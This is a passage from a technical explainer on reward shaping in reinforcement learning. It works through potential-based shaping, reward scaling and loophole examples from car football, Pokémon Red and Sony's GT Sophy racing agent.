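where a′ ranges over the actions in the next state. These expressions are equal, since Φ(s′) is the same for every a′ and can move outside the maximum. Given the same experience, both agents therefore make the same corrections forever, and their tables always differ by Φ(s). Most ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between actions in the same state, so the agents also behave identically.

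Potential-based shaping acts as a first guess at the value of each state, which experience then corrects. For a small game, Wiewiora recommends putting this guess directly into the agent's initial table of values instead of changing the reward. A designer can't easily set a neural network's initial value estimates this way, so shaping remains useful for games like car football.

The ideal potential for each state is its value under the best policy. Ng and colleagues note that this potential leaves every state with a remaining value of zero, so the agent has almost nothing left to learn. In their test grid, the agent lost 1 point per step and moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. They estimated that it would progress 0.8 squares per step, so they set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. A state eight squares from the goal therefore had a potential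 of −10.

They also built a potential from milestones in another grid, where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t at 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. This rewards progress instead of the event of collecting a flag, because the agent would lose the 8 points if a rule put the flag back. The potential also takes a fixed value when the episode ends, however many flags the agent has collected.

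An ordinary milestone bonus has no such settlement. As with a cap, giving the bonus only once stops an agent collecting it repeatedly but can still change which course of play the agent prefers, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) observes.

### When the potential points the wrong way

The guarantee covers the best policy, but an agent may take a very long time to find it. Wiewiora notes that if an agent's starting estimates are too low, the time it needs to reach a goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a game without chance, high enough starting estimates avoid this.

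The car-football potential above, Φ, doesn't change until the car touches the ball, so it gives a beginner no guidance on how to reach the ball. The designer can add a second potential for the car's distance from the ball, since any weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential. But a potential for the ball's position will discourage an agent from playing the ball back to a better-placed teammate, and the agent has to learn from goals alone that the pass is worthwhile.

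Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect of a misleading potential. They compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the exit, which often leads the agent up against an obstacle, with one based on the shortest open path. In the lava maze, with an agent that saw a seven-by-seven patch of squares, the average success rate over the course of training was 84% with the path potential, 56% without shaping and 45% with the straight-line potential. The difference between the last two was within the noise of ten runs each. Computing the shortest path requires a map, which the agent never saw, so the path-based reward contained information missing from the agent's view.

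Shaping also made agents die more often early in training, for the same reason that the car-football agent gets a shaping reward for conceding. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the exit earned a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, but only about 0.12 for the best safe step. During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with this potential, compared with 29% with the path potential and 23% without shaping.

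Even an accurate potential may not help. In the wall maze, with a smaller five-by-five view, all ten agents learned without shaping, but three of the ten trained with the path potential never did. Those three went round in loops until time ran out. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small positive reward the potential gave for standing still, similar to the 0.05 per step for leaving the ball in midfield. Failed episodes in these runs did collect more undiscounted reward than successful ones (2.5 to 2.8 points against 2.1). The researchers added a constant to the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a small penalty without materially changing the ranking of policies. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the cause remains unknown. The experiments covered only two tiny mazes and one set of training settings, but they show why a designer should compare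 a shaped agent with an unshaped one.

The size of the potential also matters in practice. If the car-football potential were 100 times larger, every policy would earn 500 points from shaping, and the goal would still add only 9.8. The policies would rank the same if their values were known exactly, but an agent has to estimate them, and a 2% error in a value of 500 is about as large as a goal. The leftover at a training cutoff could also reach about 39 points after 324 steps, so the small distortion that Khabibullaev and Dandekar could ignore would outweigh several goals.

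### Several agents learning at once

With more than one agent, the best policy depends on what the others do, so theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent's return again shifts by −Φ(s₀), so shaping doesn't affect whether a change of policy would raise that return. According to Grześ, other researchers proved the same when each agent has its own potential. This matters for opposing teams, since a ball near one goal favors only one of them.

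But most games have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a two-player game where the first player chooses between a safe branch that earns 9 and a risky branch. On the risky branch, each player picks one of two actions, and they earn 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't.

Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky branch and match in 72 of 100 repetitions. They did so every time with a potential that rose towards the matching outcome, but always settled on the safe branch when the potential rose towards the mismatch. Even this bad potential couldn't make them learn to mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. However, a simple bonus of 30 for entering the mismatch state outweighed the penalty of 10, and the agents consistently learned to mismatch.

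The guarantee is therefore stronger for a single agent, which eventually reaches the best policy even with a bad potential, provided its learning method is reliable. A bad potential may leave a group of agents permanently at an inferior equilibrium. Grześ adds that shaping can create a new equilibrium if the game stops in a state with a non-zero potential.

### Potentials that change during training

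A designer may want to improve the potential as training proceeds. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* extends the method to allow this. The sum still telescopes if the agent gives back exactly the number it received for a state, even if that state's potential has since changed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential with a model that interprets images. The model's mistakes may slow learning, but they don't change the ranking of the policies.

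Bahrpeyma (2026) is more cautious in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which examines when such guarantees survive common modern training practices, such as reusing stored experience and rescaling rewards. The paper leaves open how quickly a reward can change before learning becomes unstable. Stored experience is an obvious hazard because a reward calculated with an old potential no longer cancels against one calculated with the current potential.

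A potential Φ that depends on the action as well as the state causes more trouble. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action, or it may choose wrongly. Researchers had hoped to turn any bonus into a potential of this kind, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts later work showing that this conversion can change the best policy.

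Some recent work on language-model agents uses the idea more loosely. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts at the same task and uses their differences to decide which steps deserve credit. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives up the guarantee, arguing that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical when the true potentials are unknown. However, the guarantee holds for any fixed function of the state, so it doesn't require the true potential. The difficulty in a large environment is finding a potential that also speeds up learning.

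### What a potential cannot add

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, including any faults in that ranking. Suppose the original reward counts only goals, and the designer tries to stop the agent from ramming opponents by lowering the potential Φ by 2 whenever an opponent is out of play after a demolition. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses 1.98 points when it rams a car. It then gains 0.02 at each step while the opponent is away and 2 when the opponent returns. The discounted total of these gains is exactly 1.98, which cancels the loss, so the best policy still rams opponents if ramming helps the agent score.

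*medR* (2026) makes the same point about rewards for medical treatment. The guarantee assumes that the original reward already defines ideal behavior, but the original reward in that field was based on whether the patient died. The paper therefore still uses potentials to measure a patient's health, but treats them as part of designing the reward itself. The car-football designer also has to change the reward itself, by adding a penalty for ramming that the agent never gets back. That penalty intentionally changes which policy is best, so its weight matters in a way that the scale of a potential does not.

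## Keeping single events from dominating

A reward term's weight alone is a poor measure of how strongly the term steers an agent, because its influence also depends on how often the agent collects the reward and how long it has to wait for it. If one term outweighs the rest, the agent may learn little from the others, and a single lucky or unlucky event can affect its behavior for a long time.

### What a weight is worth

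RLGym's tutorial weights a goal 1,000 times as heavily as the agent's speed towards the ball and 100 times as heavily as the ball's speed towards the goal. RLGym adapted the tutorial from a longer guide by Zealan, the creator of the match simulator RocketSim, and the guide uses the same weights.

Suppose the car moves towards the ball at half its top speed on average, the ball moves towards the opponents' goal at a fifth of its top speed, and the agent scores once a minute. At 15 steps a second, a minute has 900 steps.

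| Reward term | Weight | Average value | Times collected in a minute | Reward in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the ball | 0.01 | 0.5 | 900 | 4.5 |
| Ball speed towards the goal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 900 | 18 |
| Goal | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The agent therefore gets only about twice as much reward from goals as from driving at the ball, and about half as much as from the ball's speed. The balance also shifts as the agent improves, even if the weights stay the same. A beginner that scores once in ten minutes gets 1 point a minute from goals.

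Having the agent choose an action every four ticks instead of every eight can have the same effect. It then earns 9 and 36 points a minute from the two continuous terms, but still 10 from goals. For an untrained agent, Zealan suggests a "giant" weight of 50 for touching the ball and a weight of 5 for speed towards it. A car driving towards the ball at top speed earns as much in ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, as it would from touching the ball once.

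Discounting also changes the comparison. At γ = 0.99, a goal 20 seconds (300 steps) away counts for only about 5% of its value, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The table compares the goal's discounted reward with the discounted value of earning each continuous term forever at the same average rates.

| γ | Half-life | Goal in 20 seconds | Ball speed towards the goal | Speed towards the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
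| 0.99 | 4.6 seconds | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9954 | 10 seconds | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 | 46 seconds | 7.4 | 20 | 5 |

These totals are only a rough guide, because an agent learns from differences between actions. A term that gave 18 points a minute whatever the agent did would have no effect on its choices. A better guide is how much a term's total changes when the agent plays better. If better play raised the ball's average speed towards the goal from 20% to 25% of its maximum, the agent would gain 4.5 points a minute, nearly half the reward for a goal.

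### Why a huge reward makes learning noisy

Suppose 10% of attacks end in a goal and a goal is worth 10 points. Attacks then earn an average of 1 point from the goal term, but each one earns either 0 or 10, so the standard deviation is 10 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 3 points.

Suppose the agent tries two kinds of attack that score equally often, but one moves the ball better and earns 0.5 points more from the continuous terms. The agent needs about 290 attempts at each attack for this difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If the goal is worth 100, the standard deviation is 30 and the agent needs about 29,000 attempts at each, because the number grows with the square of the goal's weight.

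A larger weight on goals may not even help the agent learn to score. If one attack succeeds 10% of the time and another 12%, the agent needs about 2,000 attempts at each to tell them apart. Once goals cause most of the noise in the reward, raising their weight increases the difference between the attacks and the noise by the same factor, so the agent still needs about 2,000 attempts at each.

A value function removes only the predictable part of the reward. It can learn that an attack is worth 1 point on average, but each attack will still earn either 9 points more than predicted or 1 point less. Zealan reports that the value function's error rises and falls with the frequency of events that it can hardly predict, such as goals and demolitions.

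For this reason, Zealan advises against massive goal rewards early in training, saying that they slow learning and reduce exploration. The guide's bad example has a weight of 100 for a goal, 2 for ball speed towards the goal and 1 for speed towards the ball. Zealan suggests lowering the goal's weight to about 20, and claims to have trained an agent to the level of a bot called Element with no goal reward. This is one practitioner's experience, without published measurements. Moschopoulos and colleagues describe Element as the first Rocket League bot to learn satisfactorily by deep reinforcement learning, but stronger bots followed it.

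The guide's numbers don't give a general limit for the goal's weight either. In the bad example, a goal is worth 50 times as much as a step with the ball at top speed, compared with 100 times under the guide's starting weights. At the averages assumed above, a goal is worth about 110 times as much as an ordinary step in the bad example, and 400 times as much under the starting weights. Whether a goal weight is massive therefore depends on the other weights.

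### Clipping and rescaling

Researchers working on Atari games faced the same problem because score sizes vary widely between games. Winning a rally in Pong is worth one point, while a single event in another game may be worth hundreds. DeepMind's DQN agent, which learned dozens of Atari games with the same settings, used reward clipping, which gave it +1 for any increase in score and −1 for any decrease, whatever the size.

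Clipping stops any one reward from dominating, but it throws away information about which rewards matter more. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200. After clipping, each is worth 1, so the agent has little reason to chase a ghost when pellets are nearby. If Moschopoulos and colleagues had clipped their event rewards, a goal, a shot and a demolition would all have been worth 1 instead of 10, 1.5 and 2.

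Rescaling divides every reward by the same number, often a running estimate of how widely returns vary, so a ghost is still worth 20 pellets. Some later Atari agents instead compress large values with a formula such as √(x + 1) − 1 for a positive value x. They usually apply it to the estimated return, not to each reward, and reverse it when they calculate new estimates.

| Method | Pellet | Ghost | What it discards |
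|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 10 | 200 | Nothing |
| Clipping | 1 | 1 | Differences in size |
| Rescaling, here by 50 | 0.2 | 4 | The overall scale |
| Square-root compression | 2.3 | 13.2 | The proportions, unless the agent reverses the formula |

Many current training programs rescale first and then clip only extreme values. RLGym's tutorial rescales returns by default, with a comment that users should leave the setting alone. Rescaling keeps the numbers in a range that suits the neural network, but it doesn't stop a goal from dominating. If goals already cause most of the variation and the designer multiplies the reward for scoring by ten, the divisor rises nearly tenfold. After rescaling, the reward for a goal is about the same size as before, and every other reward shrinks to about a tenth.

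### Grading touches, jumps and boost

A designer can also make a reward depend on how well the agent did something, not only on whether it did it. An agent can easily exploit a fixed reward for touching the ball by pushing the ball along. With Moschopoulos and colleagues' touch weight of 0.05, a car that touched the ball at every step would earn as much reward in about 13 seconds as it would for scoring a goal.

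Zealan recommends scaling the touch reward by the change in the ball's speed. A nudge that changes the speed by 1% of the ball's top speed then earns 0.01, while a shot that changes it by 50% earns 0.5. Bringing a resting ball to half its top speed earns the same total whether the car uses fifty nudges or one hit, so pushing no longer has an advantage.

The graded touch term used by Moschopoulos and colleagues counts only speed towards the opponents' goal, and it has a small loophole. If the ball bounces back off a wall, the agent loses nothing because it didn't touch the ball. Suppose the ball returns at 20% of top speed and the agent sends it forward again at 30%. The ball's velocity changes by 0.5 of top speed, which earns 0.125 points at their weight of 0.25. The agent could repeat this, but it would need 80 such hits to earn as much as a goal.

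Hitting the ball in the air needs a different repair. Zealan first considers a reward equal to the ball's height as a share of the ceiling's height. Agents tend to collect this by driving up a wall and hitting the ball from there, without learning to fly. The improved reward is

min(air time / 1.75 seconds, ball height / ceiling height)

with air time limited to 1.75 seconds. A car that leaves the wall for a tenth of a second and hits a ball at 80% of the ceiling's height gets only 0.06. A car that has flown for 1.4 seconds and hits a ball at 40% of that height gets 0.4. Because the smaller number sets the reward, the agent can't make up for a short flight with a high ball.

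Zealan rewards stored boost by the square root of the amount, where a full tank is 1. Filling the tank from empty to half raises the reward by 0.71, and filling the other half adds only 0.29. This fits the game because a car with no boost gains much more from a small refill than a car with plenty.

Designers still have to choose how to give the agent the square-root reward. Zealan gives it at every step and advises lowering the weight if the agent avoids using its boost. Moschopoulos and colleagues use the same square root as part of a potential, with a weight of 0.5, so an agent that burns a full tank loses 0.5 points in total and gets them back when it refills. If they had given the same reward at every step, holding a full tank forever would have been worth about 108 points at their ten-second half-life, more than ten goals.

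### Multiplying terms in Lucy-SKG

Moschopoulos and colleagues' agent, Lucy-SKG, also uses a potential for the ball's position, the ball's speed towards the goal and two combinations of simpler terms. Distance-weighted alignment combines how well the car lines the ball up with the goal and how close the car is to the ball. Offensive potential adds the car's speed towards the ball to these two. For n terms, the combined value is

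± (|R₁| × |R₂| × … × |Rₙ|)^(1/n)

with a plus sign only if every term is positive. If a car has an alignment of 0.9 but a closeness of only 0.1, their average is 0.5, while the combined value is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. A car with 0.5 on both gets 0.5 either way. The combination therefore favors a car that does both things moderately well over a car that does one very well.

The root also inflates small values, so the potential can jump when the alignment changes sign. If closeness and speed are both 1, moving the alignment from −0.01 to 0.01 raises the offensive potential from about −0.22 to 0.22. A tiny turn of the car can therefore change the potential by more than eight times the reward for a touch.

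The agent receives the change in the potential, so these terms can't build up without limit. Given the weights and ranges of the five terms, an agent can gain at most about 9.3 points from them before the rewards are shared among players, however long it plays, while a goal is worth 10. Moschopoulos and colleagues leave out the discount factor, so the reward is the plain difference in potential between steps. They explain that these differences were so small that discounting would have made many of them negative. That would not have changed the best policy, but they preferred a reward that is positive when play improves.

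The tests of the reward design used two-against-two games that ended at the first goal. Every version trained for a billion steps and was scored by games won.

| Change | Opponents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy's reward design added to an existing bot, Necto | Original Necto | 300–220 |
| Lucy's reward design in place of Necto's reward | Same agent with Necto's reward | 300–158 |
| Extra prediction tasks added during training | Same agent without them | 300–73 |
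| The agent's last five actions added to its input | Same agent without them | 300–4 |

The new reward design helped both agents, but changing the agent's observations or predictions helped more. Because the researchers replaced the whole reward function at once, we can't tell from the scores how much the multiplied terms contributed. The full Lucy-SKG beat Necto 300–54 and its successor, Nexto, 300–4. These wins are evidence that Lucy-SKG learned faster, but they don't establish that it is better than the public version of Nexto, which had trained for much longer.

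Moschopoulos and colleagues also found that the errors in Necto's value function grew after about 600 million steps, which they took as a sign that Lucy's reward was more consistent. But the two value functions predicted different rewards, so their errors aren't directly comparable.

### One bad visit to the Pokémon Center

A large penalty can do more lasting damage than a large reward. In Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game, the player explores a world, catches creatures and trains a party of up to six by fighting battles. Whidden's agent was at first rewarded only for seeing new screens, so it ran away from every fight. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, Whidden then added a reward based on the party's combined level.

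The agent began to fight and catch Pokémon. But in a Pokémon Center, where players heal their party, it also deposited some of its Pokémon in a storage computer. Its party's combined level fell sharply, by half according to *AI trained to play Pokemon Red Version behaves strangely human*. GamesRadar reports that the agent then avoided Pokémon Centers altogether and stopped healing its party.

HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* quotes Whidden as saying that if the agent loses its Pokémon, "only one time is enough" to make it avoid the building in all later games. Whidden's video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), covers the incident in a chapter called "PC Trauma". But the articles repeat Whidden's account of his own agent and don't describe a comparison run without the deposit. Whidden ran 40 games at a time, so other deposits may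 also have contributed.

The explanation is still plausible. After an unexpectedly low reward, training makes the preceding actions less likely, including walking into the building. The agent then visits less often and has fewer chances to learn that most visits are harmless. If it had received a large reward by accident, it would have returned more often and learned that the reward was unusual.

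### Rewarding only new records

One way to prevent this is to reward the agent only when its combined level exceeds the highest it has reached in the current game. If L is the new combined level and M is the previous record, the reward is max(0, L − M). The table compares this reward with the plain difference and the gain-only reward for a party that deposits a Pokémon and takes it back.

| Event | Combined level | Plain difference | Gain-only | New record only |
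|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | – | – | – |
| Party gains levels | 18 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Agent deposits Pokémon | 6 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent takes them back | 18 | +12 | +12 | 0 |
| Party gains levels | 20 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **20** | **8** |

The plain difference gives the right total but includes the sudden loss of 12 points. The gain-only reward removes the loss but lets the agent collect 12 points each time it deposits and withdraws its Pokémon. The record-based reward avoids both problems. GamesRadar reports only that Whidden adjusted the rewards after the incident, so it is unclear whether he used the record-based reward.

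The same rule works for car football. With the earlier potential for the ball's position, moving the ball from midfield to 20 metres from the goal would earn 3 points the first time and nothing on repeats until the next kick-off. As with a cap, the agent needs to observe the record or some other sign of what it has already earned.

A record-based reward also gives the agent no direct reason to avoid a permanent loss, such as releasing its best Pokémon. It also doesn't stop the agent from setting records with little effort. In Pokémon Red, a salesman offers a Magikarp, a weak Pokémon that adds five levels to the party. GamesRadar reports that Whidden's agent bought it more than 10,000 times during training.

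### Removing one term at a time

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a later reward function more systematically. Whidden was one of the researchers. Their agent started with the Pokémon Squirtle and played roughly the first fifth of the game, which includes two powerful opponents, Brock in Pewter City and Misty in Cerulean City. Its reward had four terms:

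- 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story
- 0.005 for each square of the map that the agent had not yet visited in that game
- 0.5 for each level in the party up to a combined level of 22, and 0.125 for each level above that
- 2.5 times the share of health restored, added up over the party

The researchers then removed terms or changed their weights. They trained each version five times and counted how many of seven milestones it reached.

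| Reward function | Milestones | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 4.2 | 99% | 85% | 27% | 4,275 |
| No level term | 4.6 | 95% | 79% | 31% | 4,560 |
| No healing term | 3.9 | 99% | 91% | 7% | 5,637 |
| Exploration weight ten times higher | 1.0 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3,284 |
| No exploration term | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 |

The exploration term has the smallest weight, but without it the agent barely left its starting area. At its normal weight, exploration earned about 21 points a game, compared with about 104 from events. At ten times that weight, it earned about 164 points, compared with 33 from events. Agents trained with the higher weight avoided battles and menus to save time for exploring, but they visited fewer squares than the original agent. They rarely got past Brock, and they had less time because each completed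 event extends the game by 2,048 steps and they completed fewer events.

The level term seems to have added little. Without it, the agent's strongest Pokémon reached almost the same level, about 27, probably because the events also rewarded the agent for winning battles. But its average party shrank from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6, so the term may have mainly encouraged the agent to collect more Pokémon. The version without the term reached slightly more milestones, but the results varied too much between runs to show that removing it helped.

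The healing term is harder to judge. Restoring one Pokémon from almost no health earned about 2.5 points, more than completing an event, and the agent lost no reward when its Pokémon took damage. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to farm this reward by fighting wild Zubats. Bulbasaur and Zubat each healed by draining the other's health, so the battles went on almost forever. These agents healed about 400 times a game, compared with 13 for the original agent, and never reached Cerulean City. When the healing term was removed, 26% of the agents that started with Bulbasaur reached the city.

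For Squirtle, however, removing the term may have done harm. The agent stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, and its success rate against Misty fell from 27% to 7%, although this rate also varied greatly between runs. A penalty for lost health would close the loophole, but it would also make every fight look like a loss of reward at first, as it did for the card-playing agent that stalled.

Discounting produced a further mistake when Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first Pokémon. Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, but the agent consistently picked Charmander, which was one step closer. At their γ of 0.997, a one-step delay reduces the value of the 2-point event reward by 0.006. Brock is more than 3,000 steps away, so at the moment of choice the 2 points for beating him are worth only about 0.00024, roughly 1/25 of what the agent loses by waiting one more step.

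Pleines and colleagues warn that each new reward term may introduce another exploit. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report that Pokémon Red agents often get stuck in loops, open menus repeatedly or wander aimlessly, even with heavy reward shaping. They combined frequent rewards with separate mechanisms to detect loops and repeated button presses, and limited their agent's tasks to leaving the house, reaching the tall grass and winning its first battle.

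## Balancing speed, safety and fair play in Gran Turismo

Reward terms conflict more directly in a motor race than in Pokémon Red, where they compete mainly for the agent's time. A driver who avoids every risk of contact rarely overtakes anyone, but one who ignores that risk to overtake soon collects penalties. Sony AI trained Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, to both overtake and avoid contact in the PlayStation racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe the agent's reward function, a weighted sum that they tuned by hand for each of three tracks: Dragon Trail Seaside, Lago Maggiore and the Circuit de la Sarthe at Le Mans.

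The agent controls the steering, throttle and brake ten times a second. Its discount factor is 0.9896, so a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. This half-life is close to the six seconds of track the agent can see ahead. At 200 km/h a car covers about 5.6 metres in each step, so driving at that speed forever is worth about 534 metres of progress after discounting.

### The eight terms

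The table gives each term before weighting. In the formulas, l is the distance along the track's centre line, o and w are the total times spent off course and against a wall, v is the car's speed in km/h, and Lᵢ is how far opponent i is ahead of the agent. A prime (′) marks a value at the end of the step.

| Reward term | Value at each step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | l′ − l, or 0 while off course | Drive fast |
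| Off-course penalty | −(o′ − o)v′², or −(o′ − o)v′ on Sarthe | Stay on the track |
| Wall penalty | −(w′ − w)v′² | Avoid walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty (not on Sarthe) | −(slip ratio, at most 1) × (slip angle), summed over the tyres | Keep control of the car |
| Passing term | Lᵢ − Lᵢ′, summed over nearby opponents | Overtake and defend |
| Any-collision penalty | −1 if the agent is in contact with another car | Avoid all contact |
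| Rear-end penalty | −(difference in velocity)² for each car the agent hits from behind | Avoid the most common serious fault |
| Unsporting-collision penalty (Sarthe only) | −1 for a collision that is probably the agent's fault | Avoid other clear faults |

The first four terms are enough for a time trial, in which the agent drives alone. With them, the agent learned within hours to get round a track, and within a day or two to beat 95% of a large sample of human players. It then needed at least nine more days to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap time.

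The reward needs a penalty for hitting walls partly because an agent can use them to change direction quickly. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), which describes a successor to this work, includes a wall penalty to prevent this.

### Why cutting corners needed its own penalty

The agent earns no progress reward while three or more of its tyres are out of bounds, but it can still gain by cutting a corner. Suppose a chicane has 200 metres of centre line and takes five seconds to drive properly. A car that cuts straight across in two seconds earns no reward for that time, but it spends the other three seconds at 300 km/h on the next straight. It earns 250 metres of progress in the same five seconds, compared with 200 for the car that stayed on the track. Wurman and colleagues therefore added the off-course penalty.

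The off-course penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. If the weights are set so that a tenth of a second off course at 200 km/h cancels the reward for 50 metres of progress, the same time off course would cancel 12.5 metres at 100 km/h and 112.5 metres at 300 km/h. Cars are much faster on Sarthe, so the researchers made the penalty there proportional to speed instead. With the same penalty at 200 km/h, it would cancel 25 metres at 100 km/h and 75 metres at 300 km/h. They also doubled the penalty in Sarthe's first and final chicanes, where corners are easy to cut, and withheld the passing reward there. The squared penalties could be large enough to make training the value function unstable, so the researchers limited how much one batch of experience could change it.

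In an ablation on Maggiore, they compared the four-term reward with two alternatives, training five agents on each.

| Reward function | Average lap time | Laps within the track limits |
|---|---|---|
| All time-trial terms | 114.47 seconds | 98% |
| No off-course penalty | 115.07 seconds | 90% |
| Fixed penalty per step | Over 130 seconds | – |

Without the off-course penalty, the agent broke the track limits five times as often and was slower, possibly because a car that runs wide loses grip. On Sarthe, however, an agent without the penalty learned to lap faster by cutting corners, according to Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), but the game would have given it a 28-second time penalty.

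The fixed penalty per step is the most direct way to encourage short lap times, but like a result-only reward, it gives an untrained agent almost no guidance.

### Following instead of overtaking

When the researchers put the agent among other cars, it learned to follow a fast opponent instead of trying to win. It was already earning a lot of progress reward, and overtaking risked a serious crash.

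An example shows why this was reasonable. Suppose the agent is 10 metres behind an opponent at 200 km/h and could drive 5 km/h faster if it passed. After discounting, the extra speed would gain it only about 13 metres of progress, while a crash that stopped the car for ten seconds would lose it about 346 metres. The agent should therefore attempt the pass only if the chance of a crash is below about 4%.

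The passing term changes this comparison. It rewards every metre the agent gains on an opponent who is up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, and subtracts the same amount for every metre lost. If its weight is five times that of progress, moving from 10 metres behind the opponent to 20 metres ahead adds about 60 points, while a crash loses another 146 as the opponent drives out of range. The agent now gains from attempting the pass if the chance of a crash is below about 13%.

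Like the course-progress term, the passing term is a plain difference, so the agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly dropping back and catching up. It also rewards defending a position, since the agent loses reward when an opponent gains ground.

Wurman and colleagues measured the passing term's effect in races between two teams of four cars. Cars score 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in finishing order, so tied teams get 19.5 points each. Against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, agents with the full reward averaged 19.73 points and agents without the passing term averaged 14.88. Removing the passing term lowered the score more than any of the other three changes tested.

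However, the passing reward may encourage passes that are bad tactics. A referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* noticed that three GT Sophy cars racing close together on Seaside fell behind the rest of the field. Passing and defending both slow the cars down, so an experienced driver would often follow the car in front until they caught the pack. The referee blamed a passing reward with too short a time horizon. GT Sophy's discount factor supports this explanation, since it reduces a benefit 30 seconds away to about 4% of its value. However, the referee inferred the explanation from a graph and a few videos.

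Wurman and colleagues report similar weaknesses. GT Sophy takes the first chance to pass on a straight, even if the opponent has room to use GT Sophy's slipstream and pass it back. It also fights to overtake a car that is about to slow down for a penalty, when a human driver might wait.

### Three attempts to penalize collisions

Racing rules allow some contact. Human judges, called stewards, decide who was at fault in each incident, taking into account what happened before and after it. The game's signal to the agent indicated only that two cars had touched.

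The first solution was to penalize the agent for every collision, including those that opponents caused. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the agent sometimes braked when an opponent came near or simply gave way, because staying away from other cars was the safest policy. To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

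The arithmetic is similar to the arithmetic for overtaking. Suppose the penalty for one collision cancels the reward for 1,000 metres of progress. Waiting for ten seconds loses the reward for about 346 metres, ignoring the passing term. The agent therefore gets more reward by waiting if racing on carries more than about a one-in-three chance of a collision.

The researchers next tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to identify the car at fault, but had too few labelled collisions, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. Every version left loopholes, and the agents learned to hit opponents without being penalized. Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, test drivers found the agents pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively, and warned that this would get the agents thrown out of the event.

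For the race, the researchers combined the two approaches. They gave a small penalty for any contact, so the agent could not find a kind of collision that went unpenalized. Larger penalties for clear faults then discouraged the worst driving without making the agent too cautious around other cars. The rear-end penalty is proportional to the square of the difference in velocity, so hitting a car 40 km/h too fast is penalized 16 times as heavily as hitting it 10 km/h too fast. On Sarthe, raising the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid, so the researchers added the unsporting-collision penalty instead. It applies when the agent hits a car from behind or sideswipes it on a straight, or when the cars collide in a curve, unless an opponent ran into the agent from behind.

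In another ablation, the researchers first removed only the small penalty for any collision, then removed all the collision penalties. Both versions of the agent were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting. The any-collision penalty therefore mattered even when the fault-based penalties were present.

A later version of the agent, for Gran Turismo 7, kept this combination. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists a constant penalty for any collision and a second penalty that depends on an estimate of fault and grows with the square of the difference in velocity. The later reward drops the tyre-slip penalty and adds two terms that discourage abrupt or frequent steering changes.

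### What skill and training opponents contributed

The final reward function again penalized the agent for collisions it didn't cause, yet the agent no longer gave way to everyone. Sony AI attributes this to the agent's better driving around other cars and to its training against better opponents.

The same penalty can change an agent's behaviour less as the agent's driving improves, because a skilled driver is less likely to incur it. In the earlier example, an agent with a 40% chance of a collision expects to lose 400 metres of progress by racing and 346 by waiting, so it waits. Once it is skilled enough to cut that chance to 5%, it expects to lose only 50 metres by racing, so it stays on the track and races.

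Part of this improvement came from giving the agent better information about the other cars. At first, the agent received distances along a set of rays, which could miss a car and didn't show how fast it was moving. The final version received a list of the nearest cars ahead and behind, with their positions, velocities and accelerations. A larger neural network, a better learning algorithm and practice in specially chosen situations also helped.

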